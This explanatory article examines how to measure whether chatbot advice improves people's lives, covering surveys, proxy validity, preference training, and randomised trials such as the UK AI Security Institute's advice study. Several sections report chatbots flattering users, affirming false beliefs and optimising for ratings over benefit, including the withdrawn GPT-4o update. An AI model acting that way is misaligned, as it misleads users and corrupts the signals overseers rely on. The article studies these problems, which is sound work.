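# Does AI help improve people's lives? Measuring outcomes beyond user satisfaction

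## What satisfaction ratings record and what they leave out

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to produce fluent replies by training on very large amounts of text. People use them for office work, for looking things up, and for help with personal matters such as symptoms, debts, career changes and quarrels. The easiest way to judge this help is to ask the person who has just received it. Finding out whether it did that person any good requires other measurements, most of them taken later and some of them from other people.

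Take an invented case. A woman has cancelled dinner with a friend for the second time, and the friend writes back: "Fine. Whatever works for you." The woman shows the message to a chatbot and asks what it means. The chatbot answers that the friend sounds hurt and has probably lost patience with her, and it drafts an apology that offers two new dates. The woman gives the answer a thumbs-up and sends the draft. A researcher who wanted to know whether the chatbot had helped could collect at least five things:

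- the woman's rating of the chat;
- whether she sent the reply;
- her mood three weeks later;
- whether her reading of the message was right, which means asking the friend;
- how the friend fared, and whether the friendship was any better for the exchange.

Each of these can turn out differently from the rest. The woman might like the answer and never send the reply. She might send it and feel no different three weeks later, or feel much better because she has found a new job. The friend may have typed her message while boarding a train, without any resentment. The reading would then be wrong, but the apology might still please her. Or the reading might be right and the apology might make things worse, because the friend wanted a phone call. The chatbot might instead suggest that the friend is manipulative, and the woman might believe it, end the friendship and feel relieved. She would have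 rated the answer highly, followed the advice and felt better, but the friend, who took no part in the conversation, would have lost a friendship over a message she meant kindly.

### How many people ask for this kind of help

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for mental health support range from about one in ten adults to a third of young adults, and much of the gap comes from differences in wording. The newest figure is from a survey of 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, published in JAMA Network Open on 30 November 2026. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that 34% had used a chatbot for this purpose at least once and 27% had done so in the previous month.

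The share is lower among adults overall. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. It found that 10% of adults, or one chatbot user in five, used chatbots "for emotional support or advice", while 20% of adults used them for medical advice. The woman with the curt message might well have answered no to the question about emotional support, since she wanted help with a text.

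A survey from Elon University comes closer to her request. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet had turned to AI in the past six months for at least one of seven personal, social or emotional purposes. Of that group, 53% agreed that they go to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, which works out to about 14% of online adults. The 27% is a loose category, because one of the seven purposes was amusement. The 53% is based on fewer people, the 1,000 who qualified after the polling firm YouGov screened a matched sample of 4,031 adults.

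British figures vary even more. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of weekly users, or roughly a fifth of the whole sample, turned to chatbots at least occasionally for personal and emotional support. The question gave relationship problems and important decisions as examples. The result probably overstates the national share, since respondents came from an online research panel and 93% had used a chatbot before, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a far lower estimate of 8% of UK adults for weekly use "for emotional purposes".

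Counting conversations instead of people gives even smaller numbers. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they themselves should do in their personal lives. Of that group, 12% asked about relationships, which is under 1% of the 639,000. These figures are compatible with the survey results, because someone who uses a chatbot every day for work has to ask about a friend only once to answer yes in a survey.

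### Ratings, clicks and later outcomes

A *satisfaction rating* is what a user says or signals about the help, such as a star score or the thumbs-up button under every answer on claude.ai. Developers can also train later models on these signals, so a rating may affect the answers that later users get. Ratings of chatbot help tend to be high. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reports that nearly all the Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. This matters because people can do little with an explanation they cannot follow. But a patient whom a chat wrongly reassures about her blood test may call the chat helpful as readily as a patient who understands her results correctly.

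*Engagement* means use of the product, such as asking another question, staying longer or coming back next week. *Preference* means a choice between answers, usually two shown side by side. Companies can log both at almost no cost, but neither reliably shows whether the user benefited. A user might stop after one question because the answer settled the matter or because she gave up, and she might ask ten more because the chat was useful or because it made her anxious.

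*Worth the Wait?* (2026) shows that engagement can change for reasons that have little to do with the value of an answer, such as how busy the servers are. The study used 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare the answers of two models and can vote at the end. For each increase in response time to about 2.7 times what would be expected from the answer's length and model, the share of visitors who asked a second question fell by 1.8 percentage points, while the share who cast a final vote rose by 1.3 points. Slow answers might differ from fast ones in other ways, so the study also included an analysis limited to delays caused by congestion at the provider. In that analysis, second questions still fell, by 2.0 points with a wide margin of error, but the rise in voting disappeared.

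*Advice-following* means that the user later did what the chatbot suggested. Researchers usually have to rely on the user's own report, because the conversation ends before the user acts. Anthropic names this as a limit of its own analysis, which had only transcripts to work with. Intentions are easier to measure, but they are weaker evidence because people can change their minds. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, rated how far they agreed with the statement "I would act on the advice that the AI chatbot gave me today". Following advice is also not the same as benefiting from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which about three-quarters of the people who received advice said they had followed it, but they had no lasting gain in well-being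 over a comparison group.

An *outcome* is a later state of a person's life that the help was meant to improve, measured separately from their opinion of the help. Examples include blood pressure, an exam mark, the balance of a debt, and whether two friends are still speaking. Outcomes take time and money to measure, so researchers often use a *proxy*, an easily obtained measure used in place of the outcome. A good proxy rises and falls with the outcome, which researchers can check only with data on both.

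Studies of mood and distress usually measure outcomes with a *well-being score*, a number from a standard questionnaire on mood, symptoms or life satisfaction. This score is also self-reported, but there are two reasons to trust it more than a thumbs-up. The questions are about the person's sleep, worry or enjoyment, so she can answer them without thinking about the chatbot. More importantly for measurement, people who never used the chatbot can fill in the same questionnaire, so a researcher can subtract one group's average from the other's. Habits of answering, such as a tendency to sound cheerful, occur in both groups and largely cancel out. They do not cancel completely, because people who know they received help may expect to feel better and answer accordingly.

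Some survey questions fall between a satisfaction rating and a well-being score. Gottfried and colleagues asked chatbot users whether chatbots help or hurt "how happy you are". 74% said neither, 16% said they help and 9% said they hurt. Asked about their relationships with other people, 13% said chatbots help and 15% said they hurt. To answer such questions properly, users would have to compare their lives with the ones they would have had without chatbots, which they can't observe. Answers also depend on the period the question covers. Among people with personal uses in the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI. This doesn't contradict the first survey, because these people are more devoted users than chatbot users in general, and feeling better after a chat is a smaller claim than being happier.

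### How a trial separates help from everything else

In the survey of young adults that HealthDay covered, people who had used a chatbot for mental health advice in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression. Chatbots may worsen depression, depressed people may be more likely to turn to chatbots, or something else, such as being unable to afford a therapist, may contribute to both. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) makes a similar point about isolation: when a user becomes more isolated, the assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the user may be turning to the assistant because of it, or both.

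A *randomised trial* deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the help. People who are depressed, lonely or short of money then end up in both groups in similar proportions, so a later difference between the groups can be attributed to the help, allowing for some chance variation. The group that doesn't get the help is the *comparison group*. Its members may get nothing, a leaflet, or a chat about an unrelated subject, and what they get determines what the trial can test. Comparing a chatbot with nothing tests whether it is better than being left alone, while comparing it with a chat about hobbies tests whether its advice adds anything to pleasant conversation.

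A randomized study can show that a tool improves ratings without showing that it improves outcomes. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two versions of an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App. People who used the agents were more likely than chatbot users to report feeling prepared, confident about what to ask, satisfied with the tool and willing to use it again. Because the study assigned people at random, the agents very likely caused those better reports. But participants answered immediately after the conversation, too early for anyone to know whether the appointment went better.

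A survey at the end of a chat can't distinguish relief that lasts an evening from relief that lasts a month. To tell them apart, a trial needs *follow-up*, a measurement days, weeks or months after the help. But some people drop out before then, and if those who felt worse are the ones who stop replying, the average among the rest rises even if nobody has improved.

Suppose researchers randomly assign 400 people who have just had an awkward exchange with a friend to two groups of 200. The advice group talks the exchange over with a chatbot, and the film group chats about films. Both groups start with an average of 55 on a mood questionnaire that runs from 0 to 100. Three weeks later, the advice group averages 62 and the film group 60. A study of the advice group alone would report a gain of 7 points. But the film group gained 5 points without advice, since people tend to get over awkward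 exchanges, so the advice accounts for 2 of the 7 points.

Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how widely people's scores vary. The *effect size*, which researchers write as *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). If the spread is 20 points, *d* is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1. By a common convention, 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.1 means a random member of the advice group has about a 53% chance of scoring above a random member of the film group, compared with 50% if the advice had no effect. Dividing by the spread also lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires.

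A different 400 people would have produced a somewhat different result. A *95% interval* is a range around the estimate that allows for this variation. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. In the example, the interval runs from about −2 to +6 points, so the advice may have done nothing, caused slight harm, or produced a gain as large as three times the estimate. With 2,000 people in each group and the same averages, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points. That range excludes zero, so the benefit would be fairly certain, though still small.

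The interval covers only random sampling error. Gottfried and colleagues report a margin of error of 1.6 points either way for their full sample, which is a 95% interval. Their cumulative response rate, which counts everyone who declined at any stage from recruitment onwards, was 3%. Weighting the answers by characteristics such as age and education corrects for some of that loss, but a margin of error can't show how the other 97% would have answered.

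## Can satisfaction ratings predict later benefit?

If satisfaction ratings were a good proxy for later outcomes, a company could compare two ways of answering personal questions without waiting weeks for a mood score. It could trust that the one users rated higher also did more good. But ratings have to meet a stricter condition than most people would expect before a company can rely on them like this.

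### What a proxy has to do

A correlation between ratings and outcomes doesn't show that raising ratings will improve outcomes. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who had them died more often than other patients. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs. Heart rhythm predicted death well among untreated patients, but it didn't predict the drugs' effect on survival, because the drugs harmed patients in ways that didn't show up in their heart rhythm.

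In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a proxy needs if it is to stand in for an outcome in a trial. It must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect. If *W* is the treatment, *S* the proxy and *Y* the outcome, the second condition is

P(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = P(*Y* | *S*).

Once we know someone's proxy score, also knowing which treatment she had must not improve our prediction of how she will fare. For chatbots, this means that a user's rating has to reflect every effect a reply has on her later life.

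Suppose a company tests two styles of reply on people who have fallen out with a friend. Affirming replies say the user's reaction makes sense, and questioning replies ask what else the friend might have meant. Users rate the affirming replies 4.6 out of 5 stars on average and the questioning replies 4.1. A month later, the affirming group scores the same on a well-being questionnaire as a comparison group that got no advice, while the questioning group scores higher, with an effect size of 0.3. If the company chooses by rating, it will pick the affirming style, even though only the questioning style improved well-being.

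Ratings in this invented example can still help predict which individuals benefit more. Suppose that within each style, every extra star goes with 0.2 more benefit. Users who give an affirming reply four stars then end up at −0.12 on average, and those who give a questioning reply four stars end up at 0.28. Prentice's condition fails because outcomes differ by 0.4 between users who gave the same rating. Yet if the company looked only at users of its current, affirming chatbot, it would see that more satisfied users did better and might well conclude that ratings were a sound proxy for benefit.

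The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang have a method for cases where no single proxy is good enough. They combine several short-term measures into a *surrogate index*, which is the long-term outcome that those measures predict. Researchers start with an older dataset that contains the short-term measures *S*, the person's background *X* and the outcome *Y*. From it they estimate

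*h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*],

the average outcome among people with measures *s* and background *x*. They then calculate *h* for everyone in a new trial, where the outcome isn't known yet, and subtract:

estimated effect = average *h* with the help − average *h* without it.

Athey and her co-authors were able to estimate a Californian job-training programme's effect on employment over nine years using only employment data from the first six quarters.

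The method requires Prentice's condition to hold for all the short-term measures and background facts taken together, and the link between those measures and the outcome to be the same in the old data as in the new trial. If our company built an index from ratings alone, neither requirement would be met. Its old data come from affirming replies, where each extra star predicts an outcome 0.2 higher, so the index would predict that the questioning style, rated half a star lower, does 0.1 worse, when it actually does 0.3 better. Adding more measures could help. If questioning replies work because they lead people to phone the friend, a record of who phoned within two days would capture much of the benefit. But the company would have to know that phoning matters, and it could learn this only by following some people for the full month.

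### How training favours the better-liked style

Companies usually leave much of the choice between styles to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers to the same message and say which they prefer. A second program, the *preference model*, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The chatbot then produces many answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If raters pick the affirming answer somewhat more often, training makes the chatbot more affirming, even if nobody has decided that affirmation is good for people.

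Training can also make a chatbot almost always give the kind of answer that only a modest majority prefers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the affirming answer, or odds of 1.5 to 1. In the textbook version of the method, a penalty of strength β keeps the chatbot close to its original behaviour, and the best policy under that penalty multiplies the original odds of the affirming style by 1.5 to the power 1/β. If the chatbot began by using both styles equally and β is 0.5, it ends up affirming 69% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so it affirms 98% of the time and the 40% of raters who preferred the questioning answer would hardly ever see one.

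*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains why training relies on user preferences rather than later benefit. Preferences are plentiful, with one for every pair of answers, but an outcome arrives weeks later, if at all. It may also reflect dozens of replies and everything else in the user's life, which makes it hard to say which reply deserves the credit. Retention targets and usage-based pricing also work against later benefit, since they reward continued use even when the user would be better off with less.

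In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the model had become too flattering. The company wrote that the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this may have weakened the signal holding flattery in check. Some of the company's own testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because small tests with users had looked good.

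Present-day training also uses other inputs, including written principles and model-generated examples, so the 98% figure isn't a forecast for any real product. We need evidence to know how much approval and benefit differ in practice.

### Approval in conversations that may harm the user

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Claude, using data from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They looked for what they call disempowerment, when a conversation leaves a user believing something false, making moral judgements that aren't her own, or acting against her values. A transcript seldom shows whether this has happened, so they mainly measured the potential for it. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's theory that colleagues are spying on him, or writing every message in a courtship for the user to send word for word.

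A language model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe category, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Moderate cases were much more frequent in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues measured users' approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment, and the pattern was similar across subject areas.

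This is weaker evidence than a trial would give. The finding concerns potential for harm rather than actual harm, and some users may have good reasons to want a firm answer. People who seek reassurance may also rate any reply generously, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious one. Still, the finding shows that a company couldn't use thumbs-up clicks to spot these conversations, because users tended to rate them more favorably.

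A few conversations contained signs of actual disempowerment, and users' approval of these depended on whether they had noticed it. Users who had taken on a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that they then disowned, gave far fewer. This second result is partly circular because the grading model counted expressions of regret as a sign of disempowerment. Still, the contrast makes sense, since a user who wrongly believes that her friend is manipulative has no reason to mark the chat down, unlike one who regrets a message she sent.

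Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would carry users' bias toward disempowering answers over to the chatbot. They sampled 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts that invite a disempowering answer, then used a preference model to choose among them. Relying more heavily on the model's choices didn't raise or lower the share of disempowering answers by much. This may be because the developers had trained the model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, so it didn't reproduce the bias in users' ratings. Preference training can therefore favour harmful replies but doesn't always, and the outcome depends heavily on what the raters and the preference model reward besides agreeableness.

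### Accuracy, speed and people's impressions of them

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tests more directly whether people think less of a chatbot that disagrees with them. The experiment looked at *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with or affirm the user whether or not this is warranted. It compared four versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version had instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions had instructions to put agreement first, to a mild or a strong degree, and a baseline version had no special instructions.

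The instructions made a large difference when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline, 45% for the mildly sycophantic version and 9% for the strongly sycophantic one. On ordinary knowledge questions without any pushing, all four scored between 53% and 54%.

Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 on a five-point scale with the objective version and 4.41 with the baseline. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 0.64 points, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.90. Participants also found the objective version less respectful than any of the others and less trustworthy than the baseline. The sycophantic versions were rated no higher than the baseline, which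 already agreed with users most of the time.

In a second study, 198 people drafted two emails, one to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. An automated grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final scores didn't differ detectably between versions. They were 0.03 points higher with the objective version than with the baseline (interval −0.13 to 0.18). This rules out a large difference on these emails, though a harder task might have produced one. The result also doesn't support the idea that blunter feedback makes people write better.

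So the version that got the lowest ratings in one task helped people about as much as the other versions did in a different task. Naveed and Fain can't say whether any participant misjudged the help she got, because the ratings and the writing scores came from different people. Nor can they tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or how the objective version expressed it. If they disliked how it was expressed, a developer could perhaps raise the ratings without making the version less accurate.

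People can also misjudge an outcome when asked about it directly. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer (confidence interval about 2% to 39%).

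That result describes the tools of early 2025. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many programmers kept tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the trial. Even if the slowdown no longer holds, the programmers' original misjudgment still matters for measurement. They were estimating their own working time on tasks they had just finished, and they wrongly thought AI had made them faster. People have much less to go on when they judge whether a chat improved a friendship.

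### Ratings with hindsight

One simple fix is to ask for the rating later. Three weeks after the woman in the opening example sent her apology, she knows whether her friend replied and whether they have met, and her second rating can reflect that. But she may still credit the chatbot with a recovery that time alone brought about. Late ratings also miss mistakes that the user never discovers, so they would detect a false belief less reliably than a message the user regrets. In the transcripts that Sharma and colleagues studied, most of the people who had taken on false beliefs showed no regret, and some had already ended relationships or confronted others because of those beliefs.

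Waiting to see how advice turns out is also slow, so *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the outcome instead. In ordinary preference training, an evaluator rates an AI adviser's recommendation immediately. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the evaluator first sees a simulated account of what happened after the user took the advice. If the adviser recommended a product that lacks a feature the buyer needs, the evaluator can learn this before rating the recommendation. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this training gave users better results than training on immediate feedback, and satisfaction stayed high.

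Those results show that the timing of a rating can matter even when the later outcome is simulated. But the method depends on how accurate the simulation is. A program can fairly easily predict what happens when a product lacks a feature, but predicting how a friend will take an apology is much harder. A simulator that wrongly predicts that affirming advice will turn out well would carry the old mistake into the new rating. The paper lists complex, multi-stage situations as a limit of simple simulations.

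A related idea is to have experienced people estimate the long-term benefit. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, recruited raters who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors. The raters compared popular Reddit replies to 50 posts about self-discipline with replies from two OpenAI models, without knowing which was which. They ranked the models' replies higher, and by a wider margin for long-term benefit than for overall effectiveness. In a second study, human replies that a model had polished ranked first on overall quality, but polished model replies ranked first on long-term benefit. These rankings are forecasts, because nobody followed the advice and reported back. Before using them as a proxy, a researcher would have to check them against what happened to people who got the advice.

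### Following users up

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested for long-term well-being. Users who choose it could also agree to answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. These could come from established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, or be about the particular decision the user faced. Providers would first use the answers to evaluate their models and would train on them only after checking that they were valid.

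Measuring later benefit requires many follow-up answers, which is a stronger objection to using it for training than for evaluation. In the invented example, where the two styles have a true difference of 0.3, a company that assigns users to the styles at random needs about 175 follow-up answers per style for an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. For a difference of 0.1, it needs about 1,600. Even if only one user in ten responds, the company would have to invite about 16,000 people per style, which is manageable for a chatbot with millions of users. Inviting more people doesn't fix the bias from those who never reply, however. Teaching a model which of its individual replies did good would take far more data, since each outcome follows a whole series of conversations.

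Anderson and colleagues suggest some training signals that take fewer resources to collect. Developers could score single replies for qualities that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the matter too early. They could also train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how things will turn out. The option that takes the most resources is to compare whole conversations by whether people later regretted them. The prediction model resembles a surrogate index and has the same weakness. Someone must first collect real outcomes, then collect them again when the chatbot's behaviour changes, because the link between early signs and later benefit may no longer hold.

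### Testing behaviour instead of outcomes

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests how a model behaves, so it needs no follow-up with users. The researchers wrote a design code with help from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Among other things, it forbids a chatbot to flatter users, defer to them when they are wrong, pretend to have a human life, or keep a conversation going for its own sake. The benchmark has 969 opening messages, which are either real messages to ChatGPT or rewritten versions of them, and 3,147 checks for violations. The researchers ran it on 26 models, with another language model as the judge.

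Scores have improved quickly at some companies. xAI's Grok-3 violated 67.3% of the checks, the highest rate of any model, and 19 months later Grok-4.7 had the lowest at 13.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra violated 19.2% and Anthropic's Claude-Opus-5.5 violated 28.6%, although both score higher than Grok-4.7 on a general index of ability. Giving a model extra time to reason made no difference in the one case the researchers tested.

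The opening messages have been public since May 2026, so developers could have trained on them. Huang and colleagues therefore kept 229 longer conversations secret. They tested four models from September 2026 on these conversations, and the models ranked in the same order as before, which suggests that the progress wasn't confined to the published questions.

The benchmark doesn't measure whether users of Grok-4.7 are any better off. It counts violations, which are behaviours that earlier research links to risk, and Huang and colleagues say that a violation isn't a demonstrated harm. Under the code, a chatbot also commits a violation if it presents itself as a source of comfort to someone in distress. This rule could protect people from relying on a chatbot in place of friends, or it could deprive some of them of comfort that helps. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people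 to models with high and low violation rates and measure how they fare later. Until then, developers can use the benchmark to find where a model breaks the code, but its score is another proxy whose link to well-being is unproven.

### Privacy, paternalism and the next proxy

Follow-up reduces privacy, since a useful record links what someone told a chatbot about a debt or a marriage to how they felt a month later. Anderson and colleagues accept this and propose that providers ask only volunteers and collect as little as possible. They add that companies already steer their products by engagement and retention, and that this shapes people's lives without anyone checking the results. This fairly answers the charge that follow-up is uniquely intrusive, but privacy and good measurement still conflict, because the less a provider collects and the fewer people take part, the less it learns about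 those who are doing badly.

Critics also worry that a company that trains for well-being will decide what a good life is. Some people want comfort after a quarrel rather than a lesson in seeing the other side. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) respond by distinguishing guidance that users consent to from goals that others set for them. Under their proposal, a user could ask for a system that just follows instructions or one that holds her to her longer-term aims. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest letting people choose between a "concierge" that does as they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them and a "coach" that challenges them. Users could overrule the coach or switch modes at any time. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Choice also makes measurement harder, because people who pick a coach probably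 differ from those who pick a concierge. To find out whether coaching works, a provider would have to randomly assign people who are willing to try either mode.

The hardest objection to answer is that any new measure can also become misleading once systems are trained to improve it. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see. Companies first designed these to increase clicks and likes. When they saw that clicks and likes diverged from users' longer-term interests, they switched to "long-term value". But they mostly measured this by whether people kept coming back, and people also come back to things that are bad for them. A chatbot trained on follow-up surveys might similarly learn to make users expect improvement or feel ungrateful for giving a low score. Providers can limit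 this by keeping some outcomes out of training and using them only as a check, much as Huang and colleagues did with their secret conversations. Charming users is less likely to change their blood pressure, exam marks or debt repayments than their answers to a questionnaire. For friendships, the best check may be to ask the friend.

### What AI companies measure

Companies have begun to say that satisfaction and time spent aren't enough. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cared less about clicks or time in ChatGPT than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also said it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, the kind of measure that recommender systems went wrong by relying on. In October 2025 it announced that it would add emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for new models. These tests, like the analysis of Claude conversations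 by Sharma and colleagues, measure what happens inside a chat. OpenAI researchers have also worked on a randomised trial of chatbot use and emotional well-being, but that was a one-off study, not a routine check of how users' lives go after using each new model.

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, write that evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after a model has been developed and rarely influences how companies train or evaluate it. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of running diary studies and long-term panels at the scale of a chatbot, and of tracing a change in someone's life to a particular model behaviour. Laukkonen and colleagues, a group that includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, find that most benchmarks test for failures such as falsehood or toxic language. Their call to make human flourishing a technical target is a research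 proposal and doesn't commit any of the three companies.

Outsiders can't easily tell which measure a provider prioritises when measures conflict, for example when an update raises ratings but a follow-up survey shows no benefit. Anderson and colleagues ask any provider that markets a well-being mode to state publicly whether it optimised the mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to repeat the same tests after every major update.

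## Comparing people who got advice with people who did not

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial of everyday advice. Some people talked to a chatbot about a problem in their lives and others about a hobby, and researchers asked both groups a few weeks later how they were doing. Luettgau and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, from 2,302 British adults who used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The newest version of their paper dates from 26 August 2026, according to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ. It covers 6,474 adults and adds two models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The main results are the same and hold for all three models. The two versions are not independent trials, because the newer one updates the same paper.

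### How the trial worked

Participants filled in questionnaires on their mood, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life. Next, they chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions that helped them settle on a problem. They were then randomly assigned to one of nine groups for a 20-minute chat with a chatbot. In eight groups, participants discussed their problem, and in the ninth they discussed a hobby or interest.

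The eight advice groups covered every combination of three choices in the chatbot's instructions: whether to emphasise safety, whether to give specific, actionable suggestions or general ones, and whether to use the participant's personal information. The researchers can compare the four groups whose chatbot used personal information with the four whose chatbot did not, because the other two instructions are balanced across both sets.

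Participants repeated the questionnaires right after the chat and again two to three weeks later, when they also reported whether they had followed any advice. About 95% returned for the later round, and dropout rates were similar across groups. The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items into a single well-being score and measured how much each person's score had changed since before the chat.

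### The average effect of being assigned to advice

Each participant has two possible later scores: *Y*(1) if she is assigned to advice, and *Y*(0) if she is assigned to the hobby chat. The effect on her is the difference, but nobody can observe both. A trial can estimate the average difference across everyone:

average effect = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)].

Because chance decides who goes where, the hobby group's average shows roughly how the advice group would have done with a hobby chat. If *W* is 1 for people in the advice groups and 0 for people in the hobby group, the average effect equals

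E[*Y* | *W* = 1] − E[*Y* | *W* = 0].

The analysis keeps each person in their randomly assigned group, even if they ignored the advice. Statisticians call the difference in average outcomes between the groups the intention-to-treat effect. A provider can use it to estimate what happens on average when a chatbot offers people this kind of advice, given that some of them won't act on it.

These are the main differences in the 2025 version:

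| Comparison | Measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice vs hobby chat | Said they followed advice | +16 percentage points | 10 to 22 |
| Advice vs hobby chat | Well-being right after the chat | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Advice vs hobby chat | Well-being after 2–3 weeks | −0.02 | −0.07 to 0.04 |
| Personalised vs other advice | Said they followed advice | +4 percentage points | 0.2 to 8 |
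| Personalised vs other advice | Well-being after 2–3 weeks | +0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Personalised advice vs hobby chat | Well-being after 2–3 weeks | 0.00 | −0.06 to 0.06 |

Scores of this type usually have a spread of about 1 between people, so a difference of 0.05 is roughly a twentieth of that spread. The intervals are Bayesian, so each has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Because the samples are large and the starting assumptions are weak, the intervals are close to ordinary 95% intervals.

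Right after the chat, the people who got advice felt worse than the hobby group, but not necessarily worse than before the chat. In the 2026 version, both groups improved during the chat, and the hobby group improved more. Talking for twenty minutes about a strained marriage may lift people's mood less than talking about gardening. 山下 (2026) reports in *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査*, an article for the news site ITmedia, that both groups were back at their original level a few weeks later.

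An average can hide serious harm to a few people, so Luettgau and colleagues also counted those whose symptoms got worse. On two short screening questionnaires, one for depression and one for anxiety, they counted people who crossed the usual threshold for concern or whose score rose by at least two points. Roughly 6% to 8% of people in each group got worse by these standards, with no reliable difference between groups. Without the hobby group, readers could easily have blamed the chatbot's advice for every case among the people who received it.

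### How many people followed the advice

In the 2025 version, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said at follow-up that they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. In the 2026 version, the figures were 74.6% to 79.3% for the advice groups and 55.4% for the hobby group. The hobby group could follow advice too, because a chatbot discussing photography tends to suggest lenses and places to visit.

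People were almost as willing to follow advice when more was at stake. In the 2026 version, more than 65% followed advice that a language model had graded as high-stakes, based on how much it would change the person's life, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. ぱふぅ家のホームページ also reports that 70.9% followed advice about health, 64.5% about relationships and 61.4% about careers. All three rates are lower than the overall rate, so the researchers must have calculated them from a different set of people.

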